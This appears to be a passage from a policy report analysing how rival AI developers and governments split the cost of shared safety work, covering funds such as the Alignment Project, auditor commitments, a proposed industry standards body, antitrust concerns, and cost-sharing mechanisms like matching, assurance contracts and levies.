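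In each of the four more successful cases, at least one large state started before it knew what the others would pay. The Soviet Union donated vaccine, the United States sent troops to the Gulf and money to Russia, and France went after pirates. In 1935 no state was willing to cut off the oil without the others. Having a lead state seems to make a programme much more likely to exist, but it doesn't explain why others pay and may even discourage them from paying. *Outside Options and Burden Sharing in Nonbinding Alliances* (Fang and Ramsay, 2010) presents a model in which the state that initiates an action bears a disproportionate share of the cost. The Gulf War fits this model if one counts soldiers, but not if one counts only the war's extra costs in dollars.

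Dependence on an ally best explains the payments by Japan and Germany, which together with South Korea's made up about 31% of foreign payments for the Gulf War. The other 69% came from three Gulf monarchies that had Iraq as a neighbour or had already been occupied by it, so the direct threat is enough to explain their payments. Dependence also helps explain a broader set of cases. According to E-International Relations' review of Jason Davidson's book *America's Allies and War*, Britain, France and Italy were more likely to contribute to American interventions when they valued the alliance, saw a threat to themselves, or had prestige at stake. But these were 21 decisions by allies, and rivals have less reason to please each other. An AI developer that rents computing power from a larger one is similarly dependent, but a supplier that used this to demand contributions would attract attention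 from competition lawyers.

Private benefits are the most convincing explanation for who joined the patrols off Somalia and how long China stayed. They were also a motive in the superpowers' use of vaccines to compete for goodwill. But such benefits can disappear. Russia lost much of its reason to tolerate American visitors when it no longer needed American money.

The patrols, the weapons programme and the smallpox campaign each addressed a danger common to rivals, which is the feature closest to the case for shared AI safety work. Most League members in 1935, by contrast, had little to fear from Italy itself. A common danger made cooperation between rivals possible, but someone still had to act first, and the others often took years to follow. Smallpox threatened both superpowers from the start, yet the campaign was still short of money in the early 1960s. Other G7 members were as exposed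 to stolen weapons in 1992 as in 2002.

### What the cases can't settle

These five cases show that rivals sometimes agree to pay, but not how often. All five programmes are famous, four of them partly because they worked, and proposals that rivals drop early rarely have histories written about them. Comparing five very different programmes is also unlikely to isolate a single cause, because there are nearly as many explanations as cases and several usually apply at once. Bennett, Lepgold and Unger couldn't cleanly isolate one even after studying a single coalition in detail.

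The last column of the table is the least reliable. Governments seldom announce that they refused to help because a competitor would benefit, and the evidence about France is one official's remark to a newspaper. France may have sent troops for other reasons, such as its standing at the UN. Historians could reasonably disagree about what belongs in that column.

The comparison with AI also fails in an important respect, because none of the five goods gave the recipients anything like the competitive advantage that AI research can give. Eradicating smallpox didn't help either superpower build better aircraft. Naval patrols gave crews useful experience, but a rival could get much of that from exercises. Help with guarding warheads probably freed some Russian money for other uses, which was enough to cause years of argument in Washington.

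The hypothetical fund described at the beginning left one developer $5 million better off and its competitor $25 million better off. If the first developer subtracts half its competitor's gain from its own (a relative-gains weight of 0.5), it would value the fund at minus $7.5 million and refuse to join. If both gained $5 million, as in a case closer to smallpox eradication, it would join. The smallpox campaign is therefore weak evidence about whether rivals would pay for a method like RLHF, which makes products better as well as safer.

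This precedent is more relevant to shared incident reports, security against theft, and tests for dangerous behaviour, which give competitors less to sell. But tests may still require access to unreleased models, and Russia's experience suggests that a member may eventually object more to visits by outsiders than to the cost.

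## What AI developers and governments have paid for together

In 2026 OpenAI put £5.6 million into a common research fund, offered the British government credits for its models, agreed to hire an outside auditor, and signed an international declaration that included no funding. Only the research fund pays people outside the company for work that competitors may also use, though reports often describe all four as AI companies working together on safety. The credits cost OpenAI less than their list price, the auditor will examine OpenAI's own systems, and the declaration may cost it very little.

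### Money in a common pool

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with over £15 million. According to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the first backers included Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, the Canadian AI Safety Institute, two British public research agencies and the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences. In February 2026 OpenAI, Microsoft, Australia's AI safety institute and three private funders joined them and brought the total to £27 million.

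OpenAI's £5.6 million was nearly half of the new money and about a fifth of the total. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* mentions further support from Microsoft and others but gives no amounts, and AISI's announcement has no figure for Anthropic or Amazon. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the largest companies paid the most, as the exploitation hypothesis predicts. They also can't tell whether the £27 million is all cash or includes computing power that Amazon and Microsoft sell.

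Sherwood News reported in *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (2026) that OpenAI's annualised revenue had passed $20 billion. At about $1.35 to the pound, the company's payment was less than 0.04% of that amount, or roughly three hours of revenue.

The fund received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 and paid for 60 projects in 8 countries. The grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and averaged about £450,000. At that average, paying for the other 41 shortlisted projects would have cost another £18 million, or about 0.12% of OpenAI's annual revenue. Some of the 41 presumably deserved rejection, but a developer could have made the fund much larger with a sum that is small by its standards.

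Rivals also helped pay for research that could improve each other's products. For example, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are working on an optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model during training. They want to make the results of training easier to predict, which would help with safety, but they will also test whether a technical change makes training faster, which every developer would like. Blomquist and colleagues call this entangled work. The companies may not have known about this grant when they pledged their money, but anyone who funds alignment research should expect some projects like it.

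Both February announcements promised a second round for the summer of 2026. By August, according to the fund's website, *The Alignment Project*, applications were closed and a similar programme was unlikely that year, although the AI Security Institute expected to run other academic grants. The lack of a second round removes one of the usual remedies for free-riding. If Anthropic suspects that Google is reading the results without paying, it has no next payment to make conditional on Google's.

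The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has a smaller fund. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Forum in 2023, soon after the White House obtained voluntary safety commitments from AI companies, according to Akin's *White House Partners with Industry on AI Commitments*. That October, the four companies and several philanthropic donors set up the AI Safety Fund with a little over $10 million. The donors covered part of this, so the companies paid at most about $2.5 million each on average. Google paid into this fund but does not appear among the backers of the Alignment Project. It may prefer a fund run by its own industry body, but the two decisions were years apart and Google could have had other reasons.

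### Credits, access and swaps

Researchers funded by the Alignment Project can also get cloud computing and API credits, which let them run experiments on a company's models without paying for each use. The UK's autumn 2026 budget came with a much larger offer of this kind. *Budget Bytes* (2026), a summary by the technology trade association techUK, describes a £165 million National AI Biosecurity Initiative that also gets up to £200 million in model credits and access from OpenAI and Anthropic.

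The £200 million in credits is more than seven times the funding for the whole Alignment Project, but it is the credits' face value rather than their cost to the two companies. As an invented example, if £100 of credits costs a developer £40 in computing power and scientists use only half of the credits offered, the companies would spend £40 million. Foreign governments' gifts of fuel and transport in the Gulf War were hard to price for the same reason.

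Credits also give the donor a private benefit, since scientists who build their methods around one company's model may later become paying customers. A laboratory can't use credits to hire staff or test a competitor's model. But they could still be very useful for studying whether AI makes biological weapons easier to build, because that requires running many queries on the best models.

Letting outsiders test a model before its release is another, unpriced contribution in kind. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), a law firm's monthly review, reports that in September Anthropic decided not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to AISI for testing before release, a first for a major model. Anthropic is one of the backers of AISI's research fund, so an organiser can't assume that a company that funds an institute will also let the institute's staff examine its models. The refusal is poor evidence of rivalry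 between developers, because AISI's testers work for a government.

According to Fladgate, OpenAI and Anthropic have been negotiating a legally binding agreement under which each would let the other test its commercial models for weaknesses, and both would guarantee not to keep the other's data. Neither company could free-ride, because each would get its rival's testing only by allowing the same in return. The data guarantee would limit what a competitor could gain besides safety. But the agreement would cover only models already on sale. Elon Musk had proposed that developers test each other's models before release, when the tests could still keep a dangerous model off the market.

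### An auditor for each company

The six companies that signed the voluntary White House Accord (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) met administration officials on 3 December to set deadlines (CNA, 2026). By 31 December each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models, and announce how it will check that the models don't get into computer systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027 the companies are to have minimum standards for these controls, and they will aim to have an independent board committee review compliance.

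Each of the six companies pays for its own auditor instead of contributing to a common pool, even though the public benefits if, for example, Meta's auditor finds a dangerous fault. This avoids arguments about who owes what, but duplicates some work. Suppose that developing a good set of tests costs $20 million and applying it to one company costs $2 million. Six separate auditors would cost $132 million, while six companies sharing one set of tests would pay $32 million. However, a shared auditor would see inside all six companies, and each might worry about what the auditor passed on.

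A company picks and pays its own auditor, so it can still do less than its share by choosing a lenient one. The December deadline requires it only to hire an auditor, not to pass an audit. The known dates may still help, because they make it obvious if one signatory has done nothing.

### Statements with no money attached

In November 2026, Canada, France, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands, Bahrain and ten companies signed the Paris call for AI safety and security. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Cohere among the companies. The companies promised to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut down systems that go wrong. It isn't clear how anyone will enforce these promises.

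On 4 December King Charles launched the Dumfries House Principles for AI at Buckingham Palace, with executives from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon present. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) quotes one principle, that developers and deployers should "share a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms". A negotiator could try to base a payment formula on "proportionate", but the principles are not meant to shape regulation, and responsibility for harm differs from funding research.

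Statements like these may still help an organiser, since talking made punishment work better in Alsobay and colleagues' experiments. But the players then had to decide how much to pay, and neither declaration leads to such a decision.

### A standards body paid for by industry

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, made the most ambitious funding proposal. He wanted a body that would test the most powerful AI models. It would be based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American brokers under government supervision. Developers would at first share models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Hassabis hoped the body would be running before the end of the year.

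In a passage reproduced on the legal blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), Hassabis wrote that most of the money for his proposed AI standards body would probably come from industry, and that it would need a lot to attract good engineers and pay for computing power. He also proposed a board that included independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. Peers's *Hassabis' AI Standards Idea Gets Support* lists Sam Altman of OpenAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft among the rivals who praised the idea. Their praise did not commit them to contribute, though, and the heads of the leading companies wanted different institutions. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Amodei preferred a federal agency with the power to block a release, while Altman wanted an international forum led by the United States. Taxpayers would presumably pay more of the cost of a federal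 agency.

The plan had support inside the US government at first. Fortune (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a version under the Securities and Exchange Commission, which already oversees FINRA. A draft executive order then failed to win enough support in the administration, according to Stan (2026) (*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). The three companies decided to go ahead without government oversight. The original report, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* from September, relies on unnamed people familiar with the plan, who expected a launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The companies had not announced a launch by 4 December.

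The Standards Authority for Frontier AI, as the companies tentatively call it, would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors. If it starts soon enough, it could give the six auditors under the White House Accord a common standard.

Losing the government's backing makes the Authority harder to fund. American law requires most brokers that deal with the public to belong to FINRA and so to pay its fees, but a developer can decline to join a private authority. That developer could still read any standards the Authority published, which makes the standards a public good. Certification is a club good because the Authority could refuse to grant it, and a developer will pay for it if customers, insurers or governments insist on it. Hassabis's original plan allowed for the tests to become a condition of selling in the American market, which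 would have given developers a much stronger reason to pay.

Industry money also raises doubts about independence. The Council on Foreign Relations lists independence among the unresolved questions about such a body, along with its funding and whether each developer could decide how much of its models to show. If three companies supply most of the budget, the Authority may hesitate to fail a model from one of them. Spreading the cost over more companies would reduce that risk, but smaller developers would object to paying for rules their largest competitors wrote.

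### The antitrust dispute

Aidan Gomez, who runs Cohere, a smaller Canadian AI company, accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, The Straits Times reported in September in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*. He said he accepted the need for rules but disputed who would write them. Consistent with that position, Cohere signed the Paris call two months later, alongside OpenAI and Anthropic. Gomez also has a commercial interest, because Cohere competes with the companies he accused.

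His concern makes economic sense even if the three founders have good intentions. Suppose certification costs every developer $10 million a year. That is 0.05% of revenue for a company with sales of $20 billion and 20% for one with sales of $50 million. The fee might drive the small company out of business, so the large one could have a competitive reason to pay even if the tests did nothing for safety. The same facts would also fit companies that sincerely want better tests and haven't thought much about the effect on start-ups.

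Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust agencies, had a similar suspicion. He argued that companies seeking both regulation and an antitrust exemption are asking for barriers to entry, according to The Indian Express's *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He compared the combination to digging a moat and said "everyone should be deeply suspicious". He described this as his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic.

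Amodei asked for a narrow waiver covering "certain kinds of safety conversations", while OpenAI saw no need for one. In October, however, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported that AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. These positions don't necessarily conflict, because discussing safety carries much less legal risk than agreeing on a release date.

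Officials at the Justice Department, the other antitrust agency, have been more welcoming than Ferguson. According to Mondaq, Stanley Woodward, who runs its antitrust division, offered a meeting to any frontier developer with a concern. He pointed to a 2014 policy statement under which companies may exchange technical information about cyber threats. The statement is a reasonable template for sharing warnings about AI models, but it doesn't cover the timing of releases.

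Most of the antitrust experts who contributed to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption, though many of these opponents would welcome guidance. One contributor suggested that a standards organisation could deal with safety under existing law, which is encouraging for the planned Authority. Another warned that industries have often used safety as a pretext for standards that restrict competition. A third cited a 1978 Supreme Court case in which a society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court rejected the argument, so developers probably can't defend a restriction on competition just by showing that it makes AI safer.

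Guidance would also leave companies open to lawsuits from their customers. On 18 September 2026, a group of AI subscribers filed a proposed class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged agreement to slow development, according to The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026). The complaint relies partly on executives' public endorsements of Amodei's proposal. The Justice Department's promise not to sue would not stop private plaintiffs, although a court might find the department's reasoning persuasive, according to Mondaq.

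A testing body is closer than a research fund to what these plaintiffs object to, because waiting 30 days for a review can delay a model's release. Letting the Authority force its members to wait would presumably increase the legal risk, but it would also do the most for safety. The Authority could instead publish test results and let each company decide whether to release its model. This would be easier to defend in court, but a careless developer could ignore a bad result.

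### What governments have paid for

Governments have mostly paid for their own institutions. The £120 million that the autumn budget added for AISI is more than four times what all the backers together put into the Alignment Project. In the international network of AI safety institutes, too, each government funds its own institute, and the institutes run some tests together. At the network's first meeting, which the United States hosted in November 2024, a few governments and a foundation committed a little over $11 million to research on AI-generated content.

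Free-riding still happens under this arrangement, but it is harder to see. A country with no institute can still read AISI's published work, and there is no common budget to show that it paid nothing. National institutes also have benefits that a government can't easily get from a shared one. Their staff can handle secret information, advise ministers and give the country some influence over international standards.

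*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed a more ambitious AI Safety Project, which would bring leading researchers together and give them computing power and access to advanced models. The paper compares the project to the European physics laboratory CERN and to ITER, an experimental fusion reactor. The ITER comparison is especially relevant to rivals because the United States, China and Russia are all members.

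The main difficulties they listed were getting access to models and drawing safety researchers away from frontier developers. Both have turned out to be real. AISI depends on companies to submit their models, and Anthropic withheld one. AISI has also recruited more than 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Whether those researchers' move was a loss for safety depends on what they would have done at their old companies. A researcher who leaves a company for a public institute can publish work that helps several developers, but may no longer be able to fix the model that the company is about to release.

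The Alignment Project does a small part of what Ho and colleagues proposed. It gives grants and computing power to researchers who stay at their own institutions. The governments backing it, Britain, Canada and Australia, are close allies. No group of governments that includes both the United States and China has set up anything similar.

### Who is missing

The table shows which companies have joined the arrangements that involve some cost.

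| Company | Alignment Project | AI Safety Fund, founding donors | UK model credits | White House Accord | Planning the Standards Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Amazon | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Meta | No | No | No | Yes | No |
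| SpaceX | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Nvidia | No | No | No | Yes | No |

Meta and SpaceX may be free-riding, since they train frontier models and can use the alignment research that others paid for, but their rows in the table would look the same if they thought little of that research or preferred to do their own. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, has argued that developers already have strong reasons to move at a safe pace without coordinating. If he believes that, Meta would pay for its own precautions and he would see no need for a common fund.

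Google's funding choices are harder to explain. Google has far more revenue than OpenAI, so under the exploitation hypothesis it should be one of the largest funders of the Alignment Project. It gives the project no money, although a Google DeepMind researcher sits on the advisory board. Google has backed the AI Safety Fund and the planned Authority, both of which the industry runs. It may therefore care more about control over the work than about the cost, though this interpretation rests on three decisions by one company.

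Neither free-riding nor rivalry explains OpenAI's decision to join very well. Anthropic had already paid, so OpenAI could have waited for the results. If it had cared mainly about staying ahead of Anthropic, it would have had little reason to fund research that Anthropic could use. Mia Glaese, a vice president of research at OpenAI, said that independent teams were needed to test assumptions that differed from the company's own. OpenAI also got favourable publicity from Britain's deputy prime minister at an international summit. Its contribution was about three hours' revenue, so even a modest private benefit could have been enough to justify it.

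Rivalry has affected who controls the work more than who pays for it. OpenAI and Anthropic want guarantees about each other's use of their data, and Cohere objects to its competitors writing the standards. None of the companies has publicly refused to pay into a fund because a competitor would benefit, although a company with that motive would be unlikely to announce it.

The most important governments missing are the United States and China. Neither is on the AI Security Institute's list of backers for the Alignment Project, and neither has signed the Paris call. President Trump has called warnings about AI risk "hoaxes". If he means it, his government is staying out because it sees little benefit, not because it expects others to pay. His government did broker the White House Accord, but the companies bear the cost of that agreement.

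China's absence is harder to interpret. The Alignment Project is led by an American ally, and all of its corporate backers that train frontier models are American, so Beijing might refuse for fear of helping its rivals. The backers might not want China to join either. Amodei has called for coordination between democratic and authoritarian governments, but he also supports tighter limits on China's access to chips. Chinese developers can use whatever the grantees publish even if China doesn't contribute, so their government has a reason to let others pay. Telling these explanations apart would require knowing whether AISI invited China and on what terms, which a list of backers can't show.

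## Cost-sharing rules and how to draft an invitation to pay

Google can read what the Alignment Project publishes without paying for it. An organiser who wants money from Google, or from anyone else in that position, has to offer terms that make paying more attractive than waiting for the published work.

### What each developer would agree to pay

The three-developer example, which uses invented numbers, shows how narrow the range of acceptable terms can be. Without an agreement, the large developer buys 6 units at $1 million each and the others pay nothing, although 10 units would be best for the group.

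Splitting the $10 million in proportion to benefit would charge the three developers $6 million, $3 million and $1 million. The two smaller developers would refuse, because they already get 6 units free. Four more units are worth only $1.53 million to the middle developer and $510,000 to the small one, and neither will pay more than that. The large developer therefore has to pay at least $7.96 million. It will pay up to $9.06 million, which is the $6 million it would spend anyway plus the $3.06 million the four extra units are worth to it.

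The table shows how much each developer gains or loses, in millions of dollars, compared with no agreement. The right-hand columns use a relative-gains weight, r, of 0.5. With that weight, the large developer would buy only 5 units by itself.

| Payments (large, middle, small) | Large, r = 0 | Middle, r = 0 | Small, r = 0 | Large, r = 0.5 | Middle, r = 0.5 | Small, r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
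| 6, 3, 1 | +3.06 | −1.47 | −0.49 | +3.47 | −1.63 | −0.87 |
| 8, 1.5, 0.5 | +1.06 | +0.03 | +0.01 | +0.97 | +0.24 | −0.24 |
| 8.2, 1.5, 0.3 | +0.86 | +0.03 | +0.21 | +0.72 | +0.24 | +0.01 |

Payments of $8 million, $1.5 million and $500,000 are acceptable to all three parties if they ignore each other's gains. At r = 0.5, the small developer rejects these payments because the extra research helps its rivals more than it helps the small developer. Moving $200,000 of its bill to the large developer is just enough to make the small developer accept.

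No board would sign a contract for a gain of $10,000, and no organiser could know the values precisely enough to find these shares. Asking the developers how much they value the work won't help much, because people have a selfish interest in pretending to want a public good less than they do, as the economist Paul Samuelson pointed out in 1954 (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer*, 2026). The usual cost-sharing rules are meant to raise the money despite these problems.

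### Matching

In a matching scheme, one payer promises to add a fixed amount for every dollar others give. Suppose the large developer buys its usual 6 units and offers to add $2 for each $1 from the middle developer. The middle developer pays $1 million, the large one adds $2 million, and the programme grows to 9 units. Compared with no agreement, the large developer gains about $430,000 and the middle one $220,000. A one-for-one match would achieve nothing, because the middle developer would have to pay $500,000 for a seventh unit it values at $460,000.

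A matching offer is weak when others suspect the donor would have given the money anyway. If the large developer offered to match payments up to $6 million and nobody paid, it would still want its 6 units, and the others know this. The offer is more believable if the matching money comes on top of a sum already paid, or from a government that would otherwise spend it on something else. The G7's promise to match American spending on securing Soviet weapons produced a nearly proportional split, though of pledges rather than payments.

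Quadratic funding, a newer variant, comes from a paper by Vitalik Buterin, Zoë Hitzig and Glen Weyl. Foresight Institute's *Dominant Assurance Contracts* mentions it as a different approach to funding public goods. An outside pool tops up each project's donations to the square of the sum of their square roots. Four donations of $1 million bring a project $16 million, while one donation of $4 million brings only $4 million. This rewards broad support, but a company could secure the larger sum for a project by splitting its donation among four subsidiaries. With so few developers, an organiser could probably spot this, but would also gain less from the formula than a city with thousands of small donors.

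### Minimum participation with refunds

An assurance contract collects money only if enough others also agree to pay. Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, gives the example of a town that needs a dike against a flood. A resident has two reasons to stay at home: too few neighbours may help, which would waste his work, or enough may help that he isn't needed. The mayor removes the first reason by promising to start only when enough people have volunteered. Promising to start only if everyone volunteers removes the second as well, because the dike won't be built if even one resident refuses.

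Such a contract can still fail if each resident expects somebody to refuse, because walking to the town hall to sign then seems pointless and too few residents sign. Tabarrok's remedy is to pay the signers a bonus if the contract fails.

Suppose a programme costs $30 million and is worth $10 million to each of five developers. Each agrees to pay $6 million if all five sign. If any developer refuses, those who signed pay nothing and each receive a $500,000 bonus. A developer that expects the others to sign gains $4 million by signing and nothing by refusing. If it expects someone else to refuse, it gains $500,000 by signing. Signing is better either way, so all five sign and nobody pays the bonus.

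Rivalry can undo this. If the programme would bring four developers $10 million each and the fifth $4 million, the fifth prefers to refuse when its r is above about 0.42. The organiser could let the contract go ahead with four signatures, which removes the fifth developer's veto but lets it free-ride.

Tabarrok's result also depends on the organiser knowing what the programme is worth to each party. In one of his examples with private values, a profit-maximising organiser provides the good only half the time, even though the good costs nothing to produce. An organiser seeking only to cover its costs could ask for less and would presumably succeed more often.

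*Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding* (Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas, 2021) tested refund bonuses on students in groups of ten. Each group had two minutes to raise 300 experimental dollars for a project, and everyone could see the pledges as they came in. The project was worth between 20 and 100 experimental dollars to each student, and students knew only their own figure. If the group fell short, everyone got their pledges back, in some versions with a 20% bonus.

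| Terms if the campaign fails | Campaigns funded | Average pledged by halfway | Average shortfall when unfunded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund only | 43.5% | 164 | 86 |
| Refund plus 20% on all pledges | 60.5% | 165 | 29 |
| Refund plus 20% on pledges in the first minute | 67.0% | 234 | 50 |

Campaigns without a bonus usually failed if they started slowly, because students who saw little early money stopped giving. With a bonus on every pledge, more students gave, but many waited until the last seconds and some campaigns just missed the target. Limiting the bonus to the first minute reduced this waiting and cut the average cost of bonuses from 21 to 13 per campaign. Any increase in the number of campaigns funded, compared with a bonus on every pledge, could be due to chance. A 10% early bonus raised the success rate to only 49%.

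One reason to be cautious about these results is that Tabarrok invented the mechanism he was testing. The test also included only projects worth funding, so it can't show whether bonuses would help bad ones too. Success rates fell as the students gained experience, because they left more of their pledges to the last moment. Tabarrok and his co-authors call for field experiments. *Supporting Private Provision of Ecosystem Services through Contracts* describes one pilot, which used assurance contracts to raise money for farmers who change how they manage their land.

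Somebody also has to guarantee the bonus. In the laboratory, a third of the campaigns with the early bonus failed, and a funder who promised 20% on a $30 million safety campaign could lose almost $6 million if the campaign fell just short of its target. Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas argue in *Signaling Quality* (2024) that offering a bonus signals a strong project, because weak projects are more likely to fail and trigger the payment.

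Refunds matter less if a programme is useful even when it misses its funding target. *No Refund, No Problem* (2025) tested a game in which contributions earned something even if the group missed the threshold, and nearly all groups reached it. Automatic refunds raised contributions only slightly. Letting people decide afterwards whether to take their money back worked relatively poorly. Alignment research resembles this game, since half the money still buys some research. A testing laboratory is closer to the dike, because it can't open without a minimum staff.

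*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) applies an assurance contract to AI developers. Each company promises to give away part of any extremely large profits from AI, and the promise binds only if every competitor makes it too. The paper uses the race model of Armstrong and colleagues to show that the pledge makes winning less valuable relative to losing, so companies cut fewer corners.

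Two developers with an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.3 between them face a 70% chance of disaster. If both pledge half the prize to causes they like almost as much as their own profits (a donation is a fifth as bad for them as a disaster), the leader's safety level rises from 0.3 to 0.54, the chance of disaster falls to 46%, and both expect to do better than before. Joining also costs nothing until a company is enormously rich. But Bova and colleagues acknowledge that by then the winner may be powerful enough to ignore the contract. Requiring every competitor to sign also gives each of them a veto.

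### Assessed shares

The Multilateral Fund of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, is one of the more successful systems of assessed contributions. In Barrett's scheme, as Wulfsohn reproduces it, ozone protection is an aggregate-effort good, like limiting climate change, and richer countries need to help poorer ones with the cost.

China and India stayed out of the Montreal Protocol at first. Replacing the chemicals that destroy ozone would cost them money, and rich countries had released most of those chemicals. In 1990 the parties agreed to create a fund. Industrialised countries pay into it according to the UN's scale of ability to pay and renegotiate the total every three years. The money covers incremental cost, meaning the extra expense of switching to safer chemicals. China joined the treaty in 1991 and India in 1992.

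The treaty also restricted trade in the chemicals with countries outside it, which gave countries a reason to join besides the fund. The countries that paid into the fund had their own motives too, since their citizens would suffer less skin cancer and some of their companies sold the substitutes.

With a cost-sharing formula, the parties argue once about the formula instead of every year about who pays, but the formula doesn't make anyone pay. Russia and other formerly communist countries left much of their early assessments unpaid, and UN peacekeeping has larger arrears.

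Incremental cost may be useful for AI, since the developer that most needs better precautions may be unwilling to fund them. A common programme could pay for the extra engineers and testing, but a developer could then delay its precautions until somebody else paid for them. The Multilateral Fund limited the same temptation by refusing to pay for converting factories built after July 1995.

### Benefits kept for members

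If a provider can exclude non-payers, the free-rider problem largely disappears. Tabarrok shows that when only signatories may use the good, everyone who values it above its price signs, however many signatures the contract requires. A safety programme could reserve its test results, training or certificates for those who pay.

American electricity companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the partial meltdown of a reactor at Three Mile Island. It inspects members' plants, sets training standards and circulates lessons from accidents and near misses. The plants pay for it, according to the nuclear commentator Devanney.

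INPO's members get more reliable plants for their money, as well as safer ones. A 1998 MIT study that modelled INPO's effects found fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. An INPO executive told Camacho (*A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, 2026) that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million.

Every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs to INPO, and these benefits are only part of the reason. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer owned by the industry, sells policies only to INPO members and uses INPO's inspections to set premiums, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* The government also backs INPO, which once got a plant owner's top executives dismissed by passing damaging information to the federal regulator.

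New companies have been slower to join. Camacho reported in April 2026 that only one of nine companies in a federal programme for new reactors had joined INPO's scheme for reactor suppliers. One of the others said it was too early to commit because the regulator hadn't settled its own rules. A consultant thought newcomers saw INPO as red tape because they hadn't yet seen the savings in running costs. In July, TerraPower, which was already building a plant, became the first advanced-reactor company to join as a member (Nuclear News, *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO*, 2026).

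The United States has had no comparable reactor accident since 1979, but federal regulators also tightened their rules after Three Mile Island, so INPO doesn't deserve all the credit. The reactor was already insured before the accident. Operators had also been liable since 1975 for part of the cost of a major accident at any American plant, yet they founded INPO only after one had happened. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes AI developers will build something similar before an accident.

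*Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* draws lessons for the Frontier Model Forum from consortia in nuclear power and aviation. The comparison with nuclear power has a large gap, because most American utilities had regional monopolies in 1979. A utility in Pennsylvania lost no customers by helping one in Georgia run its plant better. Oil companies compete with each other, as AI developers do, so they are a closer match. After the Deepwater Horizon spill, Claims Journal (2010) reported that a White House commission might recommend a body like INPO for offshore drilling, in addition to strong federal regulation.

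### Compulsory payment

A government can impose a levy on every developer, including companies that would never volunteer to pay, and the levy works even if the results are shared with everyone. David Robinson, who recently left OpenAI's safety team, argued for compulsion more generally when he called the voluntary White House Accord "no substitute for hard law", according to KSL's *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls*.

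Tabarrok objects in Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017) that compulsion replaces free riders with "forced riders", who pay more for a good than it is worth to them. In the three-developer example, a levy of $6 million, $3 million and $1 million creates no forced riders, since the small developer pays $1 million for a programme worth $2.3 million to it. An equal levy of $3.33 million each would make the small developer a forced rider. Tabarrok also asks how a government would know that a project is worth its cost, which is a serious problem for alignment research, though private funders don't know either.

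The design of a levy affects how carefully companies behave. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* criticises funds such as the US oil spill fund, which collects a fixed tax on each barrel. A careless company pays the same rate as a careful one and has less to fear from an accident. The objection is weaker for a levy that pays for research and leaves companies liable for the harm they cause.

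Compulsory insurance is an alternative, because an insurer can charge careless developers more and has a reason to fund research that prevents claims. A weak mandate might require about $100 million of cover for all kinds of AI accidents. The largest companies would meet it through their own insurance subsidiaries, so no money would reach a common programme. The paper proposes a mandate limited to catastrophic risks, with much more cover and no such subsidiaries, in the hope that developers would form a mutual insurer like the nuclear industry's.

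Its author works for a company that insures AI, although the company didn't fund the research. The paper describes several problems with the idea. Insurers handle risks badly when they haven't anticipated them, as with terrorism before 2001. They won't pay for speculative new ways of building AI that have no bearing on their customers' products. And if courts judge a company's care by what is normal in its industry, an insurer that covers the whole industry has a reason to keep that standard low.

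### Whom to ask first

Benjamin Franklin advised fundraisers to start with people they know will give, then show a list of those donors to people they are unsure about. He also advised them to ask the people they are sure will refuse, since they may be wrong about some of them. Cason and colleagues cite a field experiment by John List and David Lucking-Reiley that supports his advice, in which a charity attracted more and larger gifts when it already had more seed money.

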